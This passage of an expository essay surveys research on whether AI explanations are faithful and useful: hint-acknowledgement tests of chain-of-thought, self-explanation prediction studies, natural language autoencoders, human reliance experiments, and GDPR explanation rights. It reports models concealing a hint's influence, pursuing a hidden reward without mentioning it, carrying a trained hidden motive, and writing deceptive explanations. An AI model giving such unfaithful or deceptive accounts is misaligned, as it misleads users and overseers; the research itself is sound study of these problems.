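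A modern language model can explain its own answers without a separate model to write the explanation. It can also produce a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning text that it writes before the answer. Because the same model produces all of this text, the explanation and the chain of thought could draw on the computation behind the answer, but they don't necessarily do so.

### Planting a hint

One way to find out is to plant a factor whose influence researchers can measure:

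1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. If the answer changes to C, they check whether the model's text mentions the hint's influence.

The *acknowledgement rate* is the share of the changed answers whose text does so.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. Some of their prompts suggested an answer, and others included worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. These cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models' chains of thought gave other reasons. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When hints influenced their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1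 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation is no more likely to be faithful than a short one.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose parameters are public, some released in early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that contained one. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

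The rate also depends on the hint. Across the models Young tested, it was 53.9% for hints that appealed to someone's opinion and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single rate for a model is therefore a poor guide to which influences will be missing from its text.

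It is also hard to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall acknowledgement rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about someone's opinion, some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Changing the method can shift the rate by about as much as the gap between Claude's 25% and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

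Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. He infers that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and more conventional. A keyword search also can't distinguish text that credits a hint from text that dismisses it. Whatever the cause of the gap, an applicant who receives only the final answer will usually learn nothing about the hint.

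Outsiders know less about the leading commercial models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about their models' reasoning text. They looked for five indicators, including scores on a varied set of faithfulness tests, and found that no developer reports all five. Most of the published results come from private evaluations that outsiders would struggle to repeat.

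### A correct sum with the wrong method

Hint tests detect omissions, but an explanation can also describe a method that the model did not use. Lindsey and colleagues, who ran the Dallas experiment, traced how Claude Haiku 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the sum, a parallel route computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and the two results combined to give 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the one, and added the tens.

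Schoolbooks explain addition this way, and the model had presumably seen many such explanations in training. Learning to add and learning to describe addition are separate tasks, so a model can learn both without its description matching its calculation. The sentence about the guitar had the same problem, although here one model produced both the answer and the explanation.

The false account is still useful for predicting the model's answer to every sum that the model gets right. But it would mislead a developer trying to find out why the model sometimes gets the last digit right and the tens wrong, because the model has no carrying step to repair.

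### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues test this predictive kind of usefulness. Five language models act as observers and predict another model's answer to a slightly altered case, with and without that model's self-explanation. The questions come from seven datasets on matters such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

| Model that wrote the explanations | Observers' accuracy without them | With them | Share of errors removed | Cases in which all five observers were wrong despite having the explanation |
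|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations from very small models helped least, but among the commercial models larger ones did no better than smaller ones.

Mayne and colleagues call the cases in the last column "highly misleading". In one, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would stay on course again. The column may overstate how often explanations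 mislead, because it counts every case in which all five observers predicted wrongly when given the explanation, including any they would have got wrong without it.

The averages also combine very different results across topics. Explanations removed 42.8% of the observers' errors on diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where explanations from Gemma 3 12B made the predictions worse. In the income questions, changing a person's education or occupation was more likely to produce a misleading case than leaving it alone. Changing race, sex or age was not, which does not support the suspicion that models conceal their use of sensitive facts.

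Explanations from unrelated models provided most of the same benefit. When they replaced a model's own explanations, the share of errors removed fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Across the five families, the substitutes kept about 88% to 95% of the gain. The privileged access that Mayne and colleagues infer therefore accounts for only a small part of the benefit, and much of what an observer learns from a self-explanation seems to be what any competent model would have written to defend the same answer.

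The observers' own weaknesses also account for part of the gain. Without explanations, they often predicted that a small change in the case would alter the answer when it didn't. One observer made this mistake in 35.4% of such cases without explanations and 18.2% with them. Observers that were more accurate without explanations gained about 5 percentage points, while the less accurate ones gained 11 or 12. The study did not test people, who may start from a different level of accuracy.

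### How both results can hold

Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests will stop working as models improve, because stronger models follow hints less often. If a model followed hints on 1% of 500 questions, its acknowledgement rate would be based on just five explanations. They quote Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". But hints changed 29% of the answers in Young's experiment, so the objection does not yet apply to the models he tested.

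The hint test and the prediction test check different claims, so an explanation can fail one and pass the other. Suppose a bank has a language model review loan files, and one file contains a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. The model refuses the loan and attributes the decision to high credit use and missed payments. If deleting the note reverses the decision, the explanation left out a decisive factor and fails the hint test. But it may still accurately describe how the model weighs credit use against missed payments. An observer could then use it to predict the model's decisions on similar files that carry the same note, and the explanation would pass the prediction test.

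The tests also use different cases. An acknowledgement rate covers only answers that a planted hint changed, and the hints often contain information that seems improper to use. The prediction test averages over ordinary records in which the model has no obvious incentive to misreport. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well results from such harmless settings apply to models that might try to hide their reasoning.

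The applicant with the note in her file needs an explanation that would pass the first test, because the factor it would otherwise omit is the one she could contest. A developer who wants to know how the model will treat next month's applications would find the second test more useful. Neither test would have caught the false account of carrying the one, because that account omits no hint and predicts the sums correctly.

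### Reasoning text that is hard to read

Developers train chains of thought mainly because they improve answers. Bhambri and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reasoning text that helps a model most is also the clearest to people. They trained language models on four kinds of text: DeepSeek-R1's original chains, summaries of those chains, explanations of them written afterwards, and steps that a program generated and verified. They also had 100 people rate how easy each kind was to interpret. Training on the original chains gave the best performance, but people rated those chains the least interpretable.

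Mayne and colleagues compared models' short explanations to users with the same models' chains of thought. For the Qwen 3 family, observers predicted answers better from the explanations, which averaged 135 words, than from the chains of thought, which averaged 722. The models were prompted to give the important features in their explanations, whereas a chain of thought mixes those features with everything else. So a text that is easier to read is not necessarily less faithful, at least when faithfulness means helping someone predict the next answer.

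A chain of thought may also contribute little to the answer that follows it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains short and inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. When the answer stays the same, the model can't have depended on the removed or corrupted steps. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra can complete many more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could. For those tasks, a chain of thought is weak evidence that the model needed one.

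### Translating activations into words

A self-explanation is one more output of the model under examination. In May 2026, a group at Anthropic published a way of producing text from the model's activations instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model. The first, the *verbaliser*, receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. The second, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training makes the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original by minimising

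average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between the two lists of numbers. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by trial and reward, so that descriptions become more probable when the reconstructor does well with them.

The researchers report the result as

fraction of variance recovered = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The systems for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give.

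This objective doesn't require readable English, and when the researchers began with plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. So they first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when prompted to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. That step alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and a penalty kept later descriptions close to the same style. Like the older systems, the verbaliser learned its vocabulary by imitation, but it imitated another model's guesses instead of people's reasons.

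### What the independent checks found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat a good reconstruction as proof that a description is true. They checked their main examples by other means:

- **A rhyme.** Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the descriptions mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with the related words, and rebuilt both versions. They added the difference between the two, suitably scaled, to the model's activation. In about half of the trials, the model dropped the rabbit and wrote a line about a mouse or a house.
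- **A change of language.** An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.
- **An ignored result.** A rigged calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without comment. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance. A separate trace of its internal features supported this.

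The researchers also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that an automated investigator using the descriptions identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with fewer than 3% using other tools. Because the researchers already knew the motive, the successes show that descriptions can point to a real one, although most attempts failed.

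The descriptions also contain invented claims. One description for the couplet mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text the model had read. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more reliable than isolated ones. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Anthropic notes that readers can catch an invented quotation by checking the original text, but that an invented claim about the model's reasoning is harder to detect.

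### Identifying a state or describing what it does

Šekrst and Geld argue that these inventions follow from the training objective. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs a description that identifies the state, and a description can do that without being right about what the state does. They imagine a description that lists the apologetic words that trigger the state, such as "sorry", and then gives its supposed purpose, breaking bad news gently. The first part may be enough for the reconstruction. If someone replaced the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation, regardless of whether the claim was true.

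The Anthropic group's own measurements support this. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, losing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than losing a false one. But losing a false claim on a related subject harmed it more than losing an irrelevant one, so the objective partly rewards false claims on related subjects. The group tested only claims about the text that the model had read, not claims about its reasoning.

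The best reply comes from another steering experiment. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited descriptions that mentioned the reward to say that even numbers earned a penalty, and added the resulting difference to the activation. Odd answers were then more common than after a random change of the same kind. The edit replaced "reward" with "penalty", and the answers shifted as one would expect from the new meaning, whereas the edit in the rhyme experiment might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

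Šekrst and Geld accept that edited words can change what the model does, but they argue that a word has this effect by selecting a different region of activations, and that the experiment does not establish what the original state was. It might have been a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. Whichever it was, inserting "even numbers are penalised" into the model could work much as adding that sentence to the prompt would.

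They are right about the reconstruction score, since the evidence about the state's effects came from the steering, not the score. But they expect a lot from steering if they want to use it to decide whether to call a state a belief. The Dallas experiment didn't settle that kind of question about Texas either. It showed that changing a state had the effect the explanation predicted. The reward experiment showed the same thing less robustly, since its result varied with small details of the prompt and did not reappear when the researchers used the public version of the model. In the rhyme experiment, replacing Claude Opus 4.6's activation with the edited version had no effect, and only adding the scaled difference worked.

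The dispute matters most where no one can observe the right answer. The descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test in 26% of the problems from a standard programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. When the researchers rewrote test questions to look more realistic, the descriptions tended to suggest this less often. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that merely registered artificial wording would respond to the rewriting in the same way. To conclude that the model believed it was being tested, one would need a case in which such a belief and mere sensitivity to wording predict different behaviour.

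They propose reporting the two parts of each description separately and testing a sample of the claims about what a state does. An analyst would edit such a claim and rebuild the activation. If the rebuilt activation didn't change, the claim would count as unverified. If it did, the analyst would add the difference to the model's activation and check whether the output changed as the claim implies. A bank that only wants to know whether missed payments affected a refusal can skip this, because it can change the entry in the file and run the model again.

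## Whether explanations improve decisions and trust

A loan officer with a pile of applications usually sees one recommendation and one explanation for each, and has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes researchers' hope that explanations would show people when to be sceptical, for instance when an explanation doesn't make sense. In many experiments, explanations have instead made people more willing to accept both correct and incorrect advice.

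### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which people often confuse. *Trust* is a person's attitude. An officer trusts a model if she believes it will do a particular job, such as scoring applicants correctly, and accepts the risk that it won't. *Trustworthiness* is the model's ability to do that job. Either can exist without the other. *Appropriate reliance* is the behaviour of following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

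Jacovi, Miller and colleagues call trust *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a developer builds an accurate model with an attractive screen, and the officer trusts the model because of the screen. Her trust would stay the same if the model got worse, so it is unwarranted, even though the model happens to be good. Researchers can test for this by measuring people's trust, making the model worse, and measuring again. Jacovi and colleagues add that asking people whether they trust a system reveals little when a mistake would not harm them, because trust involves risk.

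In principle, an explanation could help the officer a lot. Suppose a model is right about 90% of applicants with long credit histories and 10% of those with short ones, and the two groups are equally large. Overall, it is right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But an officer who learned of this pattern could follow the model for the first group, do the opposite for the second, and be right 90% of the time.

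Afroogh and colleagues note that DARPA's programme made users' trust its central objective. But more trust can make decisions worse. If a model's advice is right for 80 of 100 applications, an officer who trusts it enough to follow it every time will get the other 20 wrong, including any they would have decided correctly on their own.

| | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
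|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70 | 10 | 6 | 14 | 84 |
| With explanations | 74 | 6 | 16 | 4 | 78 |

With explanations, she accepts 90 recommendations instead of 76, and she might well say that she trusts the model more. But she accepts four more right ones and ten more wrong ones. She did better without explanations than the model would have done alone, but she does worse with them.

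### Advice on reviews and logic questions

Raising acceptance can also look like a success when people are much less accurate than an AI system, because accepting more of everything it recommends brings them closer to its accuracy. Bansal and colleagues found this pattern in earlier research. In one study, people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help from an AI system and its explanations. The system alone was right 87.0% of the time. People and AI together did not outperform the AI alone in any of the eight studies that Bansal and colleagues compared.

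They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 completed the work in each condition. Some judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, with advice that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test, with advice that was right 65% of the time. Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some groups also saw an explanation, either words that LIME had highlighted or a passage or short argument that one of the researchers had prepared. Participants earned a bonus for accurate answers.

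On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer and confidence raised their accuracy to 89%. When they also saw LIME's highlights for the AI's answer, accuracy was 88%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Explanations brought no significant improvement over the confidence score on the other two tasks either, and replacing LIME's highlights with the researcher's made no significant difference.

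These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on those reviews themselves and learned to rely on it less.

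Participants nevertheless valued some of the explanations. One version gave reasons for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. On the logic questions, 63% of the people who saw this version called the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

LIME's highlights only approximate a model, so the results for the reviews might be a reason to use a model that people can read directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

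The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model that used two features, others saw one that used eight, and the rest had no model. Half of those shown each model also saw its formula. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models made the same rounded predictions, with one exception, so that only the presentation differed.

People who saw the two-feature formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, were the best at predicting the model's output. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature version with its formula hidden. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better, on average, by adopting the model's prediction. People who saw the two-feature formula did report more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. If the researchers had asked only about confidence,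 they might have concluded that the readable formula changed how people used the model.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's prediction, which made it far too high. People who saw a formula could have worked this out, but they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who didn't see one. The reported test statistics imply a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations, and of about 0.3 in a repeat with 750 people and lower prices. These effects are modest, but supporters of readable models would expect the opposite.

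Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, with 800 participants, they showed some people a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The warning improved their estimates, and among those who saw it, the formula no longer made a significant difference. A loan officer absorbed in a chart of contributions might similarly overlook that a 30-year-old applicant's file lists 40 years of credit history.

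The researchers used the model's weakness to design the strange apartments. They had found that weakness by reading the model's formula, which was useful for finding faults even though it hindered people who were estimating prices.

Predicting a model's output is therefore a different skill from catching its mistakes, and few explanation methods improve people's predictions. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (not the Bansal of the review experiments) tested five methods by asking people to predict a model's outputs with and without explanations. LIME helped with models that classified tables of data, and a method based on prototypes helped people predict how a changed input would affect the output. Hase and Bansal found no clear benefit elsewhere, and people's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones had helped.

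### Reasons with nothing in them

Part of an explanation's effect may come from its mere presence. In a 1970s study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copier for permission to go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the reason was "because I'm in a rush". But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Langer's group proposed that people consider a reason carefully only if something prompts them to.

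In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested how empty explanations affect trust in a diet app. Thirty people, all with a background in information technology, used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and it recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw genuine ones that mentioned calories and personal details, and the third saw empty ones, such as that the recommendation would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm".

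| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Genuine explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that the explanations made the algorithm more understandable | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With groups this small, the difference in salads could be due to chance. The answers about trust differ too sharply for chance to be likely, but the participants had nothing at stake, so by Jacovi, Miller and colleagues' standard their answers are weak evidence of trust. The study's most useful lesson is that comparing an explanation with no explanation can't show whether the explanation's content mattered. Eiband and colleagues therefore recommend adding a group that sees an empty explanation.

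People don't accept every explanation, however. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. Odd explanations can therefore make people trust a good system too little. Their distrust is sensible if the explanation reveals a fault, such as the wolf classifier's reliance on snow, but a system can also be right for reasons that look strange.

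Technical training gives only limited protection against misplaced trust. In a 2020 survey of 197 data scientists, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that respondents tended to trust popular interpretability tools too much, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues cite the study as evidence that even some mathematical understanding of a model does not prevent unwarranted trust.

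### False reasons from a language model

Explanations can be false as well as empty, and language models can easily generate false ones that are specific and fluent. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such explanations on 589 Americans. Each participant rated 20 statements from news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise the rating. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", and the explanation supported it by describing a nationwide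 bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

In the group's earlier preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and explanations added another 0.32. Explanations also reduced belief in true headlines more than wrong labels alone did.

Danry and colleagues also report that false explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They had not registered this comparison in advance, and it is harder to interpret because they measured persuasion by how far a rating moved. Someone who correctly rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point after honest feedback but down three after false feedback, so people who start out roughly right have more room to move in the wrong direction. The comparison with bare labels is less exposed to this problem because both groups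 received wrong feedback.

Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation was logically invalid, meaning that its reasons did not support its conclusion. But people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a false explanation.

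These were arguments about the world, not accounts of how GPT-3 had reached its answers. The distinction may matter little to a reader. A loan officer who reads that an applicant will default "because her industry is shrinking" is also reading an argument, and the officer can't tell from this whether the model used that fact. The researchers had selected GPT-3's most relevant explanations, so the experiment tested it at its best. Current models write far better, which could make false explanations more convincing, but the experiment did not include them.

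In 2025, Sunnie Kim, who led the *HIVE* experiments on image explanations, and colleagues asked 308 people to answer questions with a language model's help. Here too, explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation was inconsistent, perhaps because sources and inconsistencies gave them something to check.

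### When checking costs less than solving

Explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. Suppose an AI system labels 8,633 as not prime. Confirming this by hand takes many divisions. If the explanation is that 89 × 97 = 8,633, anyone can check the answer with one multiplication, which would also show whether the explanation was wrong.

Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, built an account of reliance around this comparison of costs. A person with an AI's answer can accept it, work out the answer alone or check the explanation. Accepting costs the least effort, so people will check only if checking is easy enough, or the result important enough, to be worth it. Vasconcelos et al. tested the idea in five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. They changed the difficulty of the task, the clarity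 of the explanation and the reward:

- When the mazes were harder, people used the explanations and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction.
- When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and accepted more wrong answers.
- When a correct answer earned a larger bonus, people accepted fewer wrong answers.

People also gave up some of their pay to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to understand. Vasconcelos et al. conclude that people who accept too much advice do so at least partly as a strategic choice. This helps explain the null results in other studies. Reading a beer review takes about as long as studying the highlighted words in it, so someone who wants to check the AI's answer may as well read the review.

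Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations help a person and an AI make better decisions together than either would alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations don't. A person can verify a route through a maze by following it to the exit. A table of contributions may show a loan officer that credit use added 1.8 to an applicant's score, but it doesn't show whether the applicant will default. It can still help her verify the data by directing her to an entry worth checking against the applicant's bank statements.

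### Making people think first

Another remedy changes when the advice appears. In the third apartment experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. People did not give significantly more weight to the readable two-feature model than to the hidden eight-feature one. This time, people who saw a formula were no worse at correcting the prediction for the strange apartment. They may have noticed the three bathrooms while making their own estimate, before the formula could distract them.

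Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this approach in 2021 with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. They compared ordinary explanations with three *cognitive forcing functions*, designs that interrupt the habit of accepting advice. People had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, wait for its recommendation, or click to request it. These designs significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. But people found them more demanding, as Danry and colleagues note, and gave the worst ratings to the most effective ones, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would probably have rejected those. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

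Tim Miller, whose survey argued that explanations should suit human conversation, went further in his 2023 paper *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* He proposed that in many cases a system should give evidence for and against each option a person chooses to consider, rather than recommend an answer and then defend it. He called this *evaluative AI*. The refused applicant's loan officer might ask about approving the loan, refusing it or offering a smaller one. The software would list the 90% credit use and two missed payments as evidence for refusal, and the applicant's three years of credit history, which lower her score slightly, as evidence against it. The officer would then have to weigh the evidence to reach a decision.

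Miller argued for this design but did not test it in an experiment. The design might reduce blind acceptance, but it also gives up some of the benefit of an accurate model. On ordinary apartments, people made their estimates worse by departing from the model's prediction, and loan officers might do the same. If the software takes its evidence from feature attributions, the bank also has to choose a reference customer, and that choice can change what counts against the applicant.

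### What the pooled experiments show

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations tended to beat both partners when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved a decision, where developers usually offer explanations.

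Vaccaro and colleagues also checked whether features of the experiments explained why their results differed. Neither explaining the AI's answers nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to how the human-AI combination compared with the better partner. This finding is an average, so some explanations may have helped and others done harm, as the maze and apartment experiments suggest. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved people conversing with a language model. Still, the result makes it hard to justify adding explanations to a system on the assumption that they generally improve decisions.

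### What the results mean for the four positions

The apartment experiments are a problem for people who put faithfulness first, because the formula described the model exactly and still made a serious mistake harder to catch. An accurate explanation is therefore not enough to improve a decision. False explanations can still do harm, though. The law students who saw a surrogate without race, like the readers of GPT-3's false reasons, were worse placed to judge than people who saw no such explanation. Rudin could also reply that a developer should have found the bathroom problem before anyone used the model, as the researchers did by reading the formula.

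The results show that people who want explanations to fit human understanding can't use satisfaction to measure success, because users liked explanations that didn't make them more accurate and disliked interfaces that did. The results also support part of this view, since whether a true explanation helped depended largely on attention and effort. A review by Hoffman, which Afroogh and colleagues describe, also supports it. Among 34 systems from 2019 to 2021, explanations that adapted through interaction contributed most to users' understanding but were the most underused.

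The evidence best supports the view that an explanation's adequacy depends on its purpose. The same formula helped people predict a model, helped researchers find the model's weakness and hindered people judging an unusual apartment. Nobody could have inferred all three results from the formula's accuracy or from how much people liked it. The drawback of this view is that a bank has to run a separate experiment for each use, with the people who will do the task.

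Supporters of testing can point out that a confidence score did as well as explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiments and was much simpler to provide. But the results mean that they have to test the decisions people make with a model as well as the model itself, because a model that is right 84% of the time may lead to better or worse decisions depending on who uses it and what the screen shows.

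These experiments measured whether people who receive advice make better choices. None gave the explanation to someone in the refused applicant's position or tested whether that person could use it to find a wrong entry and get it corrected.

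## What accountability requires: the mechanism or the reasons

The refused applicant has legal rights that loan officers in an experiment don't, because the bank has to answer to her for its decision. *Accountability* is an institution's duty to answer for a decision to someone who can judge and sanction it. A bank could try to meet this duty by disclosing the mechanism (its formula or model) or by giving reasons the applicant can use. European and American law both mainly require reasons, which must be true of the decision, but they do much less to ensure that anyone checks whether the reasons are true.

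### The dispute over a European right to explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect people. Where it allows such decisions, Article 22 generally lets the affected person ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the result. Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation. The words "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in recital 71, in the non-binding preamble.

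In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore contained no right to an explanation of a particular decision. Legislators had considered including one in the binding text but took it out. Articles 13 to 15 do require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", but Wachter and her co-authors thought this covered only how a system works in general, because Articles 13 and 14 mostly apply before there is any decision to explain and Article 15 repeats their wording. On this reading, the applicant could learn that the bank scores people on credit use, missed payments and length of credit history, but not why her own score was 2.0.

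Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that a right to meaningful information about the logic is a right to explanation, even if the law doesn't call it that. They thought information was meaningful only if it helped a person exercise her rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that anyone could separate the system from the decision so neatly. A trained model normally gives the same output for the same input, so someone who fully understands the system and knows the applicant's data can work out how it reached her result. This works for the bank's three-feature formula but helps little with a model that nobody can read.

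### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A dispute in Austria brought the question to court. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the firm to disclose the logic involved. The firm challenged the order, claiming that its method was a trade secret.

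In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the firm had broken the GDPR. The firm had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but this was not enough for her to understand how it had arrived at the score. The firm gave her nothing more after the ruling, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, thought the firm had already done enough. CK then sued in Vienna's administrative court.

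That court noticed something worse than a vague explanation. The information CK had received, including the score, showed her to have very good credit, while the assessment that the phone operator relied on had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who concluded that the firm had to disclose at least:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
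- the mathematical formula that produced the score;
- the value that the formula gave her on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

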